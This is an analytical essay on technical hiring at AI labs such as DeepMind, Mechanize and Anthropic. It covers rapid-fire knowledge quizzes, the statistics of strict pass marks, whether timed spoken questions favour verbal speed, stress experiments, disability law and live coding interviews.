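*Applying for technical roles*, by Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca, is DeepMind's own description of its hiring process. In it, Feryal Behbahani, a research scientist, recalls four phases: a chat with a recruiter, technical interviews, research interviews and a culture interview. The technical phase included a coding interview and a "technical quiz" on computer science, statistics, mathematics and machine learning, for which she advises candidates to revise broadly. The piece is undated but was written for International Women in Engineering Day, probably in June of 2020, 2021 or 2022. It mentions Reverb, a software library that DeepMind released in 2020, and never uses the name Google DeepMind, which the company took in April 2023.

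Mihaela Rosca, a research engineer, adds that interviewers are trying to assess problem-solving, so candidates should explain their answers. This is hard to reconcile with the interviewer who froze. Either interviewers differed, or DeepMind loosened the format after early 2020.

Chip Huyen writes in *Alternative interview formats* that DeepMind was the company best known for such quizzes, that its quizzes lasted two to three hours, and that it abolished them. Candidates had started passing around a leaked list of the questions, which she says "might be why" DeepMind stopped. Her account is also undated, though it cites a news story from 2020.

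DeepMind still asked later candidates factual questions. In Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2021), a candidate reported a first stage of basic questions on machine learning, mathematics and statistics. Another, in Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2022), had three one-hour interviews, on mathematics, machine learning and computer science, and found them "more like conversations". This candidate's list of questions and the list from 2020 both include Newton's method and Bayes' theorem, so DeepMind evidently kept asking about some of the same topics.

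But the questions in the 2022 list test more than memory. One asks why the formula for the Taylor series, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at a single point, contains 1/n!. Someone who has only memorised the formula will get stuck. Differentiating xⁿ n times leaves n!, and dividing by n! cancels it, so the series has the same derivatives as the original function at that point.

The range of subjects then seems to have narrowed. Glassdoor's *AI Research Engineer Interview* (2024) describes a single round covering statistics, linear algebra, calculus, discrete mathematics and the fundamentals of machine learning, followed by a coding round. *ML/Research Engineer interviews 2025* is by a candidate who went through every stage at DeepMind in mid-2025, starting with a screen on the basics of deep learning. The candidate reports that DeepMind rejected people almost instantly if they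 couldn't say what logistic regression is (a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome). In December 2025, a Glassdoor reviewer reported one interview on machine learning fundamentals and two on coding. In June 2026, another described a one-hour machine learning round made up mainly of spoken questions about core concepts.

Not every candidate gets a rapid-fire round. One candidate interviewed in May 2026 had two research interviews and two coding interviews. Rora's *2024 Interview Guide for AI Researchers* lists no quiz for research scientists at DeepMind, but it does list an interview in which they debug a machine learning program. The guide draws on interviews with researchers, but it is weak evidence because Rora sells interview coaching.

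The reports suggest that DeepMind dropped the two-hour quiz on four subjects but still asks factual questions aloud. In mid-2026, candidates usually seem to get about an hour of these questions on machine learning, plus separate coding interviews, though this varies somewhat between roles and teams. Candidates still need to revise, even though Huyen is probably right about the old quiz.

The style of question may also have changed. A question at DeepMind led the 2025 candidate to distinguish direct questions, such as "Can you explain what diffusion is?", from overview questions, such as "Tell me ALL regularization methods you know" (ways to stop a model fitting its training data too closely). Overview questions are harder because they contain no cues to help recall, and the candidate thinks they are better at identifying people with experience.

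Even a direct question can go deep if the interviewer follows it up. An interviewer, not necessarily at DeepMind, asked the same candidate about batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a neural network using their average and spread over a batch of examples. The interviewer then asked how to do this when the batch is split across several machines. Averaging the machines' standard deviations gives the wrong answer. Each machine can instead send its mean and the mean of its squared values, because the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The candidate hadn't known this but worked it out under questioning. A strict rapid-fire round would have left no time for that.

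### The case for quick questions

Trencseni makes the best argument for the format, after more than ten years of conducting five to ten interviews a month. He thinks simple questions about baseline knowledge give the strongest signal of any technical interview, provided the interviewer asks many of them across a wide range of topics. For example, an interviewer might ask a Python programmer to explain the difference between passing by value and passing by reference. Someone who uses Python every day can answer this without preparing, but someone who only lists it on their résumé often can't.

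He calls it completely useless to ask candidates to reproduce something they could look up, such as Floyd's algorithm for finding shortest paths in a network. Such questions favour people who have just left university or have time to study for interviews. The distinction between baseline knowledge and trivia is sensible but hard to apply. A Bayesian statistician should know what a conjugate prior is, but for an engineer who trains language models the question is closer to trivia. DeepMind's old quiz probably contained both kinds of question.

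A broad quiz also depends less on any one topic. A candidate who has never seen a particular graph problem can fail a whole coding interview because of it, but in a quiz of 30 questions, a gap like that loses them one mark. Interviewers can ask everyone the same questions and agree on the right answers beforehand, which is much of what makes structured interviews work. A quiz may also be fairer than a conversation about past projects. Trencseni avoids such conversations because nobody can verify the stories, and because candidates from little-known companies have less impressive ones to tell. Job knowledge tests are also among the better predictors of job performance, though a fast spoken quiz may predict it less well.

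People share the questions on a fixed list, so an employer that asks everyone the same 30 questions will eventually be testing who has seen them, as DeepMind may have discovered. Replacing the questions solves this, but then candidates in March take a different test from those in June, and one test may be harder.

The last advantage is that candidates have little time to cheat. In *The 3 minute postdoc interview*, an academic who runs a molecular simulation group explains why they began using a rapid-fire screen to hire postdocs who could combine chemistry with AI. Chatbots had made the coding exercise they used to set "close to redundant", and applicants' published code was often the work of several people. Many applicants looked right on paper but couldn't explain the basics of work they said they had done.

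So the group drafted seven questions that any suitable candidate should be able to answer. Three of them were:

- What is the "T" in ChatGPT?
- What is positional encoding?
- What is the difference between L1 and L2 regularization?

The "T" stands for transformer, the neural network design behind the chatbot. A transformer uses positional encoding to keep track of word order. L1 and L2 regularization both penalise large weights, but L1 tends to push many weights to exactly zero, while L2 only shrinks them.

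About a day before the interview, the academic told applicants that it would start with basic questions and end early if their answers weren't satisfactory. If an applicant paused for more than a few seconds, the academic gave a hint, then moved on to the next question after another pause. About 70% of the interviews ended after roughly three minutes, which shocked the students who had helped write the questions.

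If 70 of 100 applicants fail, interviewing those 70 for three minutes each takes three and a half hours, while half an hour each would take 35 hours. Allowing only a few seconds per answer also protects against AI help, because candidates don't have time to type a question into a chatbot and read the reply. The protection is probably weaker against software that listens to the call and displays answers unprompted, since short factual questions are the easiest kind for it to answer.

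The academic used this screen mainly to check whether applicants had the understanding their CVs implied. The score mattered less, and the academic relaxed the pass mark from every answer right to about four out of seven. Someone who claims to have built a model for a paper should be able to explain its central idea without preparation. Checking such claims is a narrower use of quick questions than ranking people by how much they know, and it is easier to defend.

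The academic worries that the format may put shy or anxious people at a disadvantage and reject some who would have been excellent. The screen led to two hires, both of whom the academic calls "fantastic". This is encouraging but can't show that the screen worked, because nobody knows how the people stopped at three minutes would have done.

### Twenty-six out of thirty

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models attempt tasks such as adding a feature to a program, according to its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*. It sells these to frontier labs, whose models learn from the grades they receive on the tasks. Mechanize is not a frontier lab itself and doesn't train models. Its candidates are software engineers, and the advertised job requires no machine learning experience.

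An anonymous candidate called the company's interview "absurd" in a Glassdoor review, *Junior Software Engineer Interview*, posted on 1 April 2026. After 15 minutes of introductions, the interviewer asked rapid-fire questions about operating systems, networking, and the parts of a website that run in the browser and on the server. The candidate counted 26 correct answers out of 30 and was rejected within 15 minutes.

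Both the account and the score come from one candidate. The interviewer may have marked some answers differently, or rejected the candidate for something else, such as the introductions or the probability question the review also mentions. But suppose Mechanize had a fixed pass mark, and 27 out of 30 was enough. We can then work out how much luck such a round would involve.

Treat the 30 questions as a random draw from everything the interviewer might have asked, and let p be the share of that material the candidate knows. The chance of getting exactly k questions right is:

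C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 30. Adding up the results for k = 27, 28, 29 and 30 gives the chance of passing. The table also shows the same calculation for a seven-question screen, under the postdoc interviewer's original standard and the relaxed one.

| Share of the material known | Passes with 27 of 30 | Passes with 7 of 7 | Passes with 4 of 7 |
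|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 70% | over 99% |
| 90% | 65% | 48% | over 99% |
| 80% | 12% | 21% | 97% |
| 60% | under 1% | 3% | 71% |
| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

A candidate who knows 90% of the material fails the 30-question round about 35% of the time because the questions happen to cover what they don't know. One who knows 80% passes about 12% of the time. If both apply, there is roughly a 4% chance that the weaker one passes and the stronger one fails. So the round usually ranks candidates correctly, but it rejects many who know nearly all the material. The candidate's 26 correct answers are consistent with knowing anywhere from about 70% to 95% of the material.

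Thirty questions are a fairly good measure by the standards of interviews. If applicants know 80% of the material on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reliability of a 30-question score is about 0.67, compared with about 0.32 for seven questions. For 120 questions, which would fill two hours at a minute each, it is about 0.89, so DeepMind's old quiz benefited from its length. The harm comes from setting a strict pass mark close to the scores of many good candidates, then passing or rejecting them on a difference of one mark.

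The relaxed postdoc screen has a much lower pass mark of four out of seven. Hardly anyone who knows 80% of the basics would fail it. Many weak candidates would pass too, but this does little harm at a first stage because interviewers can identify them later in the interview. The original pass mark of seven out of seven would have rejected more than half of the candidates who knew 90% of the material.

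The calculation ignores the fact that knowledge comes in clumps. A candidate who has never studied networking will miss several questions together if the list is heavy on networking. The calculation also assumes that people can always say what they know. *ML Job Interviews* (2026), by a researcher who accepted an offer from DeepMind, describes sometimes going blank on familiar material. The researcher did badly on a question about forward and reverse KL divergence, two ways of measuring how far one probability distribution is from another, despite having dealt with both in two papers. The postdoc screen includes almost the same question as a bonus.

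Even a small rate of such lapses matters a lot near a strict pass mark. If a candidate who knows 90% of the material goes blank on one in twenty of the answers they know, their chance of getting at least 27 out of 30 falls from 65% to 35%. The round will also select for verbal speed, as critics of the format argue, if slower speakers go blank more often when someone is waiting for an answer.

### What Mechanize does instead

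Mechanize's *How we interview software engineers* describes its current process, which has three stages and takes five hours. The first stage is a half-hour call with a recruiter. In the second, candidates have three hours to build a web app and are strongly encouraged to use AI coding tools. An engineer then spends an hour asking them about the code. Those who pass have a half-hour conversation, usually with the chief executive or chief technology officer.

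Candidates' reports are broadly consistent with this. The build was already in use in February 2026, according to Glassdoor's *Mechanize Software Engineer Interview Questions*, so the rapid-fire interview in the April review either took place earlier or overlapped with the new process. One candidate had to explain parts of the code line by line and say how the app would behave in hypothetical situations. The candidate thought the aim was to check that they understood the app and hadn't just let the AI write it.

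Mechanize holds the discussion only if the build is good enough. One candidate reported on Glassdoor that they were rejected at 4:19 pm, a minute before their discussion was due to start. An applicant can therefore spend three hours on the test and never speak to an engineer, whereas the old round took them much less time. The company has shifted much of the burden of the first technical test from its staff to candidates.

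Mechanize says that earlier versions of its interview process put more weight on "rapid technical recall", and that it changed the process as it learned which interviews predict job performance. It has published no data to support this, but the claim is more interesting than most of its kind because Mechanize can measure performance better than a research lab can. According to its job description, each engineer owns a task from the first idea to the final checks, a typical task takes about a week, and the company judges people mainly by how many tasks they ship a month. Its reviewers also give feedback on every task.

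Mechanize would struggle to check whether quiz scores predict output because it has only around 35 staff, not all of them engineers. Even if all 35 had taken the same quiz, the correlation between their scores and output would have to be about 0.46 or higher for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and range restriction makes a correlation that high unlikely. Finding no relation would therefore be weak evidence against the quiz.

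The company may have learned something informally. If two or three people who easily answered the questions then struggled to ship anything, a small company would notice and might reasonably act on it.

The better argument for the change is that it brings the test closer to the job, which a company can judge without statistics. Mechanize's engineers write little code directly, because "humans writing code is too slow". They spend most of their time instructing coding agents, checking the results and working out why an agent failed. Building an app with AI tools for three hours is close to that work, while remembering how a network protocol operates is at most a small part of it.

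Mechanize still asks questions aloud. In the hour after the build, candidates have to answer on the spot, without knowing the questions in advance. But the questions are about a program they finished minutes earlier, so there is no list to leak or memorise.

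## Do timed spoken questions select for verbal speed?

In a rapid-fire round, an interviewer may mark a candidate wrong because they don't know the answer, or because they know it but can't find the words before the interviewer moves on. Critics of timed interviews think employers lose many good people for the second reason, and that those who pass do so partly because of verbal speed, meaning how quickly a person can find an answer and say it clearly.

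### Who makes the criticism

In the most ambitious version of the argument, *Slowness is a Virtue*, Schwichtenberg argues that institutions that measure intelligence by how quickly people reach a known goal end up funding only "sprinters". In this account, sprinters have little reason to try research where nobody knows the direction, because speed doesn't help there. They then rise to leadership and design institutions that reward people like themselves.

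If Schwichtenberg is right, research labs should worry more than most employers, because a list of definitions doesn't test the intuition that Jack Clark says Anthropic wants from senior people. But Schwichtenberg's evidence is thin. One example is Marilyn vos Savant, who writes a magazine puzzle column and whom Guinness listed for the highest recorded IQ. We can learn very little from her career about people who do well in interviews at DeepMind.

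The writer Malcolm Gladwell applies a similar argument to hiring. In Indeed's *Should You Hire a Neurotic Tortoise?*, he describes his New Yorker colleague Sheelah Kolhatkar, who works slowly because she is conscientious and worries about mistakes, and says hiring systems discriminate against people like her. Knowledge at Wharton adds that Kolhatkar used to be a hedge fund analyst and was miserable, because the job required quick decisions about other people's money. Her experience there supports testing for speed when a job requires it, since a test could have spared both her and the fund a bad match.

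Engineers mostly make narrower complaints. In *Technical Interviews Reject the Wrong Engineers*, Fagner Brack argues that much of what skilled engineers know is tacit, and that they can't put it into words on demand. In a June 2026 discussion of the article on the forum Hacker News, one commenter said they had recently failed a 30-minute screen that involved fixing a problem in unfamiliar code. They like to gather context before starting on a solution, and concluded, "My brain just doesn't work that quickly." Another thought such interviews select for "a confident first shot", and so fill companies with engineers who write code fast but can't maintain it.

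In *Algorithms interviews*, the engineer Luu reports failing more than half of the interviews that test algorithm problems, even though a decent part of Luu's value to employers has come from solving the kind that appear in phone screens.

The largest collection of complaints is in *Hiring is Broken* (Behroozi, Parnin and Barik, 2019), which gathered 46,115 Hacker News comments on interviews and closely analysed the five busiest threads. One developer, interviewing for another job at their own company, went blank on a question about a web framework. They could think again once their boss reminded them that they had taught the interviewers that subject six months earlier. Stories like this show that people do go blank on things they know, but not how often, because forum threads about bad interviews attract people who have had one.

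Nearly all of these complaints are about live coding. Even the rejected Mechanize candidate's Glassdoor review didn't single out the pace. The main exception is the concern in *The 3 minute postdoc interview* about shy and anxious applicants.

The criticism of timed spoken questions combines three claims: quick answers raise the score, the job needs little of that quickness, and employers therefore reject better candidates than the ones they hire. Each claim needs its own evidence, because employers can still hire good people using a test that heavily favours speed.

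### Do quick answers raise the score?

In a power test, everyone has time to attempt every question, so the score depends only on correctness. In a speed test, the questions are easy but there are too many to finish, and the score is the number completed. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* defines a speeded test as a mix of the two, in which most people run out of time but are still marked on correct answers.

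A rapid-fire round doesn't fit any of these definitions neatly, because the interviewer gets through the whole list but limits the time for each question. How much the limit matters depends on the question. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* explains that people generally become more accurate as they slow down, up to the point where extra time stops helping. Someone who works with language models reaches that point within a second or two when asked what the "T" in ChatGPT stands for. The same person might need a minute and a pencil to explain why the formula for the Taylor series contains 1/n!. A five-second limit wouldn't affect their answer to the ChatGPT question but could easily make them fail the Taylor series one.

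Studies of response times support this distinction. *An IRT–Multiple Indicators Multiple Causes (MIMIC) Approach* reports that on the easy items of a reasoning test, fast responders were almost always right and slow responders did worse. On the hard items, slow responders did better. Similarly, *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* reports that faster work went with success in reading, which is largely automatic, but with failure in problem-solving, which takes deliberate effort. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* reports that the relation between speed and success has no consistent direction across complex tasks in general.

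A quick, correct answer to "What is a Jacobian?" is reasonable evidence that someone knows the subject well, but on a question that calls for reasoning, a candidate who needs 20 seconds may be better than one who answers faster.

The best experiment on time limits themselves is Gonthier's *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023), in which 295 French students did 18 puzzles that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern. One group had no time limit, another had 20 minutes, and the third had 10. Twenty minutes was plenty, since the untimed group took 12 minutes on average and almost all of them finished within 20.

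Even so, the students with 20 minutes worked faster than the untimed group from the first puzzle. They finished in about 10 minutes on average and scored 0.35 standard deviations lower. They also felt less confident and used worse strategies. Running out of time can't explain this, because the 99 students with the time limit left only four puzzles unanswered between them. Gonthier found lower accuracy even after allowing for the time spent on each puzzle, so the time limit itself seems to have made people think less well.

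For an employer, it matters more whether the limit changes who scores highest, because if everyone loses the same number of points, the same people get hired. In the earlier research that Gonthier reviews, scores on timed and untimed versions of the same puzzles correlate very well, and time pressure doesn't change people's rank order much. But timed scores also reflect differences in speed, and they correlate better with other timed tests than with untimed ones. Scores became less reliable under the 10-minute limit.

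The puzzles were done silently on a screen, so the results can't establish how people perform on a spoken quiz. A quiz depends more on how fast someone retrieves facts from long-term memory, which the main theory of cognitive abilities treats separately from speed on simple mental tasks. Gonthier notes that researchers don't yet know how the different kinds of speed are related. A candidate who is slow to recall the name of a theorem may therefore be quick at reading code or spotting a flaw in an experiment.

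Spoken answers add another possible source of error, because interviewers may reward people for sounding good. Extraverts and confident speakers have an advantage in an open conversation. They probably gain less from a round in which the interviewer marks 30 short answers right or wrong, though the interviewer still has to decide whether a hesitant, half-finished answer counts. Nobody seems to have measured how much extraversion affects scores in such a round.

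Quick answers probably raise the score, but the size of the effect is unknown. It should be small when the questions are easy and candidates can take a few seconds without penalty, and larger when the questions need working out.

### An experiment on being watched

Critics of technical interviews often cite *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 50 computer science students at North Carolina State University, 12 of them women, and randomly assigned them to solve a problem in public or in private. Two women withdrew, leaving 26 people in the public group and 22 in the private one.

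Participants had up to 30 minutes to write a program on a whiteboard that finds the longest stretch of text without a repeated character. Given "abcabcbb", for example, it should return "abc". In the public setting, participants had to think aloud while an experimenter stayed nearby, without interrupting and giving only brief replies to questions. In the private setting, the experimenter left and closed the door, and participants didn't have to explain anything. Both groups wore glasses that tracked their eye movements.

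The researchers ran each solution on three test cases. The median score was three in private and one in public, and the paper's much-quoted statement that being watched cuts performance by more than half is based on these medians. The average score was 31% lower in public, at 1.58 compared with 2.29 in private. In the public group, 16 of 26 people failed to produce a fully correct program, compared with 8 of 22 in the private group.

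The students who were watched rated their frustration and stress at 11 on a 21-point scale, compared with 7 for those who worked alone. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner on average, though this could be chance. Many of those who failed while being watched never traced their code through an example to check it, which people working alone did more often. One watched student worried that pausing would make them seem slow. So being watched may make people hurry and skip checks that would have caught their mistakes.

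*Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, Behroozi's 2022 doctoral dissertation, reprints the study with a table of every participant. The table makes the result look less secure. The difference in scores is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but if being watched made no difference, a gap in pass rates at least as large as the one observed (10 of 26 against 14 of 22) would arise by chance about 15% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

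Nearly the whole gap in pass rates between the public and private groups comes from ten women. None of the six women in the public group succeeded (one ran out of time), while all four in the private group did. The men's pass rates were almost the same, with 10 of 20 succeeding in public and 10 of 18 in private.

Chance alone would produce such a clean split among ten people only about once in 200 times. But the researchers noticed the pattern after looking at the data, and anyone who compares enough subgroups will find a pattern by chance. The perfect record in private also leaves out at least one woman. Both people who withdrew were women, and one of them withdrew from the private room after misunderstanding the problem, with nobody there to ask. The headline of NC State's press release, *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, is much bolder than co-author Chris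 Parnin's statement in it that a larger sample would be needed to draw firm conclusions.

The study was also limited to one problem and students from one university, with no real job at stake. The experimenters were nearly all women and stayed silent, so the study can't show what effect a helpful or hostile interviewer would have. Nobody followed the students into work, so it also can't show whether the private scores better predicted who would be a good engineer.

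It also changed two things at once, because the public group was watched and had to talk. Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022), in *Asynchronous Technical Interviews*, tried to separate the two effects by having 24 other students record themselves thinking aloud with nobody present. Those students passed 79% of their test cases, compared with 53% for 24 students from the earlier public group. Two raters judged the explanations effective in 83% of the recordings and 54% of the public sessions. The students working alone also spoke faster, at 81 words a minute compared with 69.

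This suggests that being watched does more harm than talking. But the comparison is weak, because the students who recorded themselves had different problems, an hour instead of 30 minutes, and a keyboard instead of a whiteboard. The difference in speech is the most interesting result for rapid-fire rounds. If an audience slows people's speech, verbal speed in an interview is partly a reaction to the interview, and an employer can't assume that a candidate who speaks haltingly there would speak as haltingly among colleagues.

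Neither experiment tested quick questions. A rapid-fire round may be worse for nervous people than a whiteboard interview, because they have no time to settle down. Behroozi and colleagues point out that a technical interview resembles the Trier social stress test, which psychologists use to induce stress reliably. Participants in that test give an interview-style talk and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. DeepMind's old quiz, in which candidates answered mathematics questions aloud for two hours, resembles it even more closely. But a short question requires less sustained concentration than writing a program, so stress might affect the answer less.

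### Does the job need quick answers?

One commenter in the June thread replied that explaining technical details in conversation with colleagues is the job, and that the critics misunderstand this. People keep insisting that engineers must be able to talk to others, the commenter wrote, then complain that interviews are unfair to those who do well alone in a room.

Another commenter agreed that talking is part of the job but pointed out that people think first, then work out how to say it, then talk, and often go away and think again. This seems closer to how research works, since a colleague can usually answer a hard question the next morning without losing anything. A quick verdict may be worse than a slow one when an engineer is checking an AI agent's output.

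Some work at a lab needs speed. When a training run fails, thousands of expensive chips may sit idle until somebody finds the fault. A manager who has to approve or reject six proposals in an hour benefits from knowing the basics without looking them up. But this work depends on diagnosing faults and making decisions quickly, which is only loosely related to reciting definitions.

Behroozi's dissertation distinguishes the stress of deadlines from performance anxiety, or stage fright, which comes from being judged while thinking. Employers can reasonably care whether someone copes with deadlines, since the job has them, but someone may suffer badly from performance anxiety in interviews and hardly ever at work. One Hacker News commenter told an anxious candidate that the real problem was "in your head" and that they should relax. That may be decent advice for the candidate, but it doesn't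 make the interview score more accurate.

A stronger reply is that quick recall is evidence of regular practice, which is why Trencseni likes simple questions. This fits the finding that fast responders do well on easy items. Although he strongly favours quick questions, he also uses longer tasks to judge depth for senior roles, such as writing a small database that keeps its data on disk.

But candidates can get faster by rehearsing for interviews, which makes quick recall weaker evidence of real use. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) summarises a survey of 131 people preparing for software interviews, which found that they rarely practised coding while talking and being watched. Those who do practise this way probably gain an advantage that has little to do with the job. In the press release on the 2020 experiment, Behroozi says the system particularly favours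 people who can afford to take time off to prepare.

Karat, which sells technical interviews, accepts in *Interview Insights* that interviews are partly a speed test but says only large differences in speed matter. Solving a problem in 10 minutes rather than 100 may show real skill, while a difference of two minutes "is hardly meaningful". The same reasoning suggests that an interviewer asking short questions should care whether a candidate can answer, but not whether the answer takes three seconds or ten. A rapid-fire round that cuts people off after a few seconds makes that difference decisive.

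The critics are probably right that research jobs need little of this kind of speed, but that doesn't show that employers are hiring the wrong people.

### What the employer loses

A worked example shows how much damage a test can do by rewarding speed. Suppose knowledge and verbal speed are unrelated among applicants, and measure each in standard deviations from the average. A rapid-fire round gives:

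score = 0.8 × knowledge + 0.6 × speed

The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, so the score also has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose job performance correlates 0.5 with knowledge and 0.1 with speed. The round's validity is then:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

A pure knowledge test would have a validity of 0.50, so rewarding speed lowers validity very little. But if speed doesn't help at all on the job, the round's validity falls to 0.40, which is a real loss but still about as good as the average job knowledge test.

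A test can select strongly for speed and still predict performance well. Suppose the employer hires the top 3%, who score on average 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. Their average speed would be 0.6 × 2.27, or 1.36 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical hire would talk faster than about 91% of applicants. The hires would also exceed the average applicant by 1.81 standard deviations in knowledge and 1.04 in performance. With the pure knowledge test, the performance advantage would be only slightly larger, at 1.13.

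Slower candidates do much worse. The table shows how much a candidate has to know to reach the top 3% at each speed.

| Verbal speed | Knowledge needed, in standard deviations above average | Share of applicants who know that much |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 1.60 | 1 in 18 |
| Average | 2.35 | 1 in 107 |
| One standard deviation below average | 3.10 | about 1 in 1,000 |

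With 1,000 applicants for 30 posts, an employer using this round would hire only 13 or 14 of the 30 who know the most. The other posts would go to people who know somewhat less but say it faster. The critics are therefore right that the employer would reject better candidates than some of those it hired. Its hires would still be good, as the employer claims, so the harm would fall mainly on the people it rejected.

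The example also shows why the criticism sounds so convincing to people inside a company. Knowledge and speed are unrelated among applicants, but their correlation among the 30 hires is about −0.77, because a slow speaker has to know a great deal to be hired, while a fast one can get in with less. Among the hires, faster speakers would also perform slightly worse on average (a correlation of about −0.19), even though speed helps a little among all applicants. A manager who saw fast talkers disappoint and slower ones excel might conclude that the interview is worthless, even though its validity is 0.46.

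A former IT instructor in the June thread describes this pattern among students. Some did brilliantly in exams and interviews but struggled with real problems, while quieter people with average interviews became excellent builders. Such stories are compatible with a bad test, but a fairly good one would produce them too.

The weights in the example are invented. If the 0.8 and 0.6 were swapped, so that speed counted for more than knowledge, validity would be 0.38, or 0.30 if speed were useless on the job. The loss of validity would be smaller if knowledgeable people tend to answer faster, as they seem to on easy questions. No employer has published the figures needed to tell which case applies.

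### Who is most at risk, and what the law requires

An average validity can hide large errors about particular people, because verbal speed depends on more than personality.

People usually find words more slowly in a second language, and they also have to decode a fast spoken question before they can start answering. A researcher who learned statistics in Mandarin may know exactly what a conjugate prior is and still need a few seconds to find the English term. Labs recruit worldwide and do most of their work in English, so they can reasonably require people to follow a technical discussion, which is a lower standard than answering at once.

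Someone who stammers may know the answer but be physically unable to say it. Many people who stammer replace difficult words with easier ones, but a technical term often has no substitute. Pressure to hurry also tends to make a stammer worse. If the interviewer takes the silence for ignorance and moves on, the candidate loses the mark for a reason unrelated to what the round is meant to measure.

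Anxiety is harder to deal with because nearly everybody has some. Gonthier's review describes studies in which removing time pressure in mathematics helped anxious people most, and others that found no such effect. Pressure can also hurt strong candidates more than weak ones. When the stakes rise, performance sometimes drops most among people with a large working memory, who normally do best on reasoning problems.

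In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, unless this would cause undue hardship. The Act also has a rule about tests that is relevant to rapid-fire rounds. When an applicant's disability impairs their speech, the employer must choose and run its tests so that the results reflect the skill in question and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure speaking skill itself.

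An employer that says its round tests machine learning knowledge would therefore struggle to defend marking a candidate down for a stammer. It would have a better case if it said the round tested fast discussion and could show that the job required this skill. Some small safety organisations have fewer than the 15 employees needed for federal law to apply, but state laws can still cover them, such as California's, which applies to employers with five or more.

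The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 applies to employers of any size, so it covers both DeepMind's London office and small charities. An employer must make reasonable adjustments when its usual procedure puts a disabled applicant at a substantial disadvantage, provided it knows about the disability or could reasonably be expected to. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome had asked to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test. The employer refused, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling in her favour. The same reasoning could apply to someone who asks to type answers instead of saying them.

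These laws protect some slow speakers but not others. A severe stammer or an anxiety disorder can count as a disability in both countries, but ordinary interview nerves and speaking English as a second language do not. Laws against national-origin discrimination may still help second-language speakers if an employer demands more fluency than the job needs.

Extra time is the usual adjustment for a written exam. For a rapid-fire round, an employer could present each question in writing as well as aloud, accept typed answers, or allow 30 seconds per question. None of these is expensive. The larger obstacle is that candidates generally have to ask for them, which means telling a prospective employer about a disability before it has decided to hire them. Many would probably rather do the round without an adjustment.

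Imbue, an AI company, avoids this problem in its live coding stage by offering a take-home exercise to anyone who feels they consistently do badly in live interviews. According to its *Our technical hiring process*, it doesn't ask for a diagnosis. Candidates then take different tests, so Imbue has to decide how to compare their scores, and it doesn't explain how it does this. But an employer that already uses several formats loses little by letting nervous candidates choose one that suits them.

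### The biases of slower formats

Replacing a rapid-fire round with a take-home test changes who is at a disadvantage. Take-home tests favour people with free evenings, and a commenter in the June thread says applicants hate them because they are too long and feel like unpaid work. Someone with small children may well prefer 30 quick questions to a weekend project.

Talking through past work gives people time to think, but another commenter warned that it selects for people who have "failed up" through a series of jobs. The commenter's reasoning was that companies usually take more than a year to dismiss a weak engineer, who then leaves with a better résumé. Recorded answers remove the interviewer, but Avery and colleagues found that they put many applicants off.

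An easier option is to keep the quick questions but remove most of the time pressure. An interviewer can wait ten seconds before moving on and let the candidate return to a missed question at the end. In the worked example, cutting the weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.3 and raising the weight on knowledge to 0.95 gives a validity of 0.51. This is slightly higher than the validity of the pure knowledge test, because speed still helps a little on the job. Ten more seconds per answer would add only five minutes to a 30-question round.

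### A study that would settle it

A lab could test whether speed affects the ranking of candidates without waiting for job performance data. It would divide a large set of questions into halves of equal difficulty. Each applicant would answer one half aloud, with five seconds per question, and the other half in writing, with a minute per question, under supervision so that nobody could consult an AI model. The lab would randomise which half came first and which half was spoken.

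If the two scores ranked applicants almost identically, after allowing for the unreliability of each, the complaint about verbal speed would have little support. In the worked example, the correlation between the scores would be about 0.8. A few hundred applicants would be enough to tell these results apart, and a popular lab could find that many in a month. To separate the effect of speed from that of speaking, some applicants could answer aloud with a minute for each question.

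Finding out whether the faster candidates do better work would take longer, because the lab would have to keep both scores out of its hiring decisions and wait for performance ratings. The criticism is right if the spoken score doesn't help predict those ratings once the written score is known, because the time limit then adds only noise and unfairness. If it does help, quick recall reveals something about candidates that a slower test misses.

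The second study is difficult because the effect is small. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 between speed and performance, after accounting for knowledge, would take about 600 hires, and more if managers' ratings were noisy. Only the largest labs hire that many people in a year, so smaller organisations would have to pool their results.

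## Live coding interviews and the use of AI by candidates

Nearly every engineer who applies to Anthropic or OpenAI has to write code while an interviewer watches. Candidates get more time to think than in a rapid-fire round, but being watched lowered scores in the whiteboard experiment at North Carolina State. A newer problem is that AI models can solve most of the questions faster than candidates can.

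### An hour of live coding

The labs don't publish their questions. Most of what outsiders know comes from companies that collect candidates' reports and sell interview preparation. These companies benefit if the interviews seem hard, but their accounts agree on the main points.

At Anthropic, many candidates take a timed online test before any live coding interview. Hello Interview's *Anthropic Software Engineer Interview Guide* describes a 90-minute project on CodeSignal, such as building a small in-memory database. The project usually has four levels, and candidates must pass all the tests at one level to unlock the next. Each level adds requirements to the same program, so untidy code from the first level is hard to extend by the third.

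Candidates tend to run out of time on Anthropic's coding assessment, according to interviewing.io's guide, *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, so speed affects their scores. One engineer could learn exactly what the instructions meant only by running the code repeatedly and seeing which tests failed. Some candidates have advanced with imperfect scores and others have failed with perfect ones, so Anthropic must consider something besides the score.

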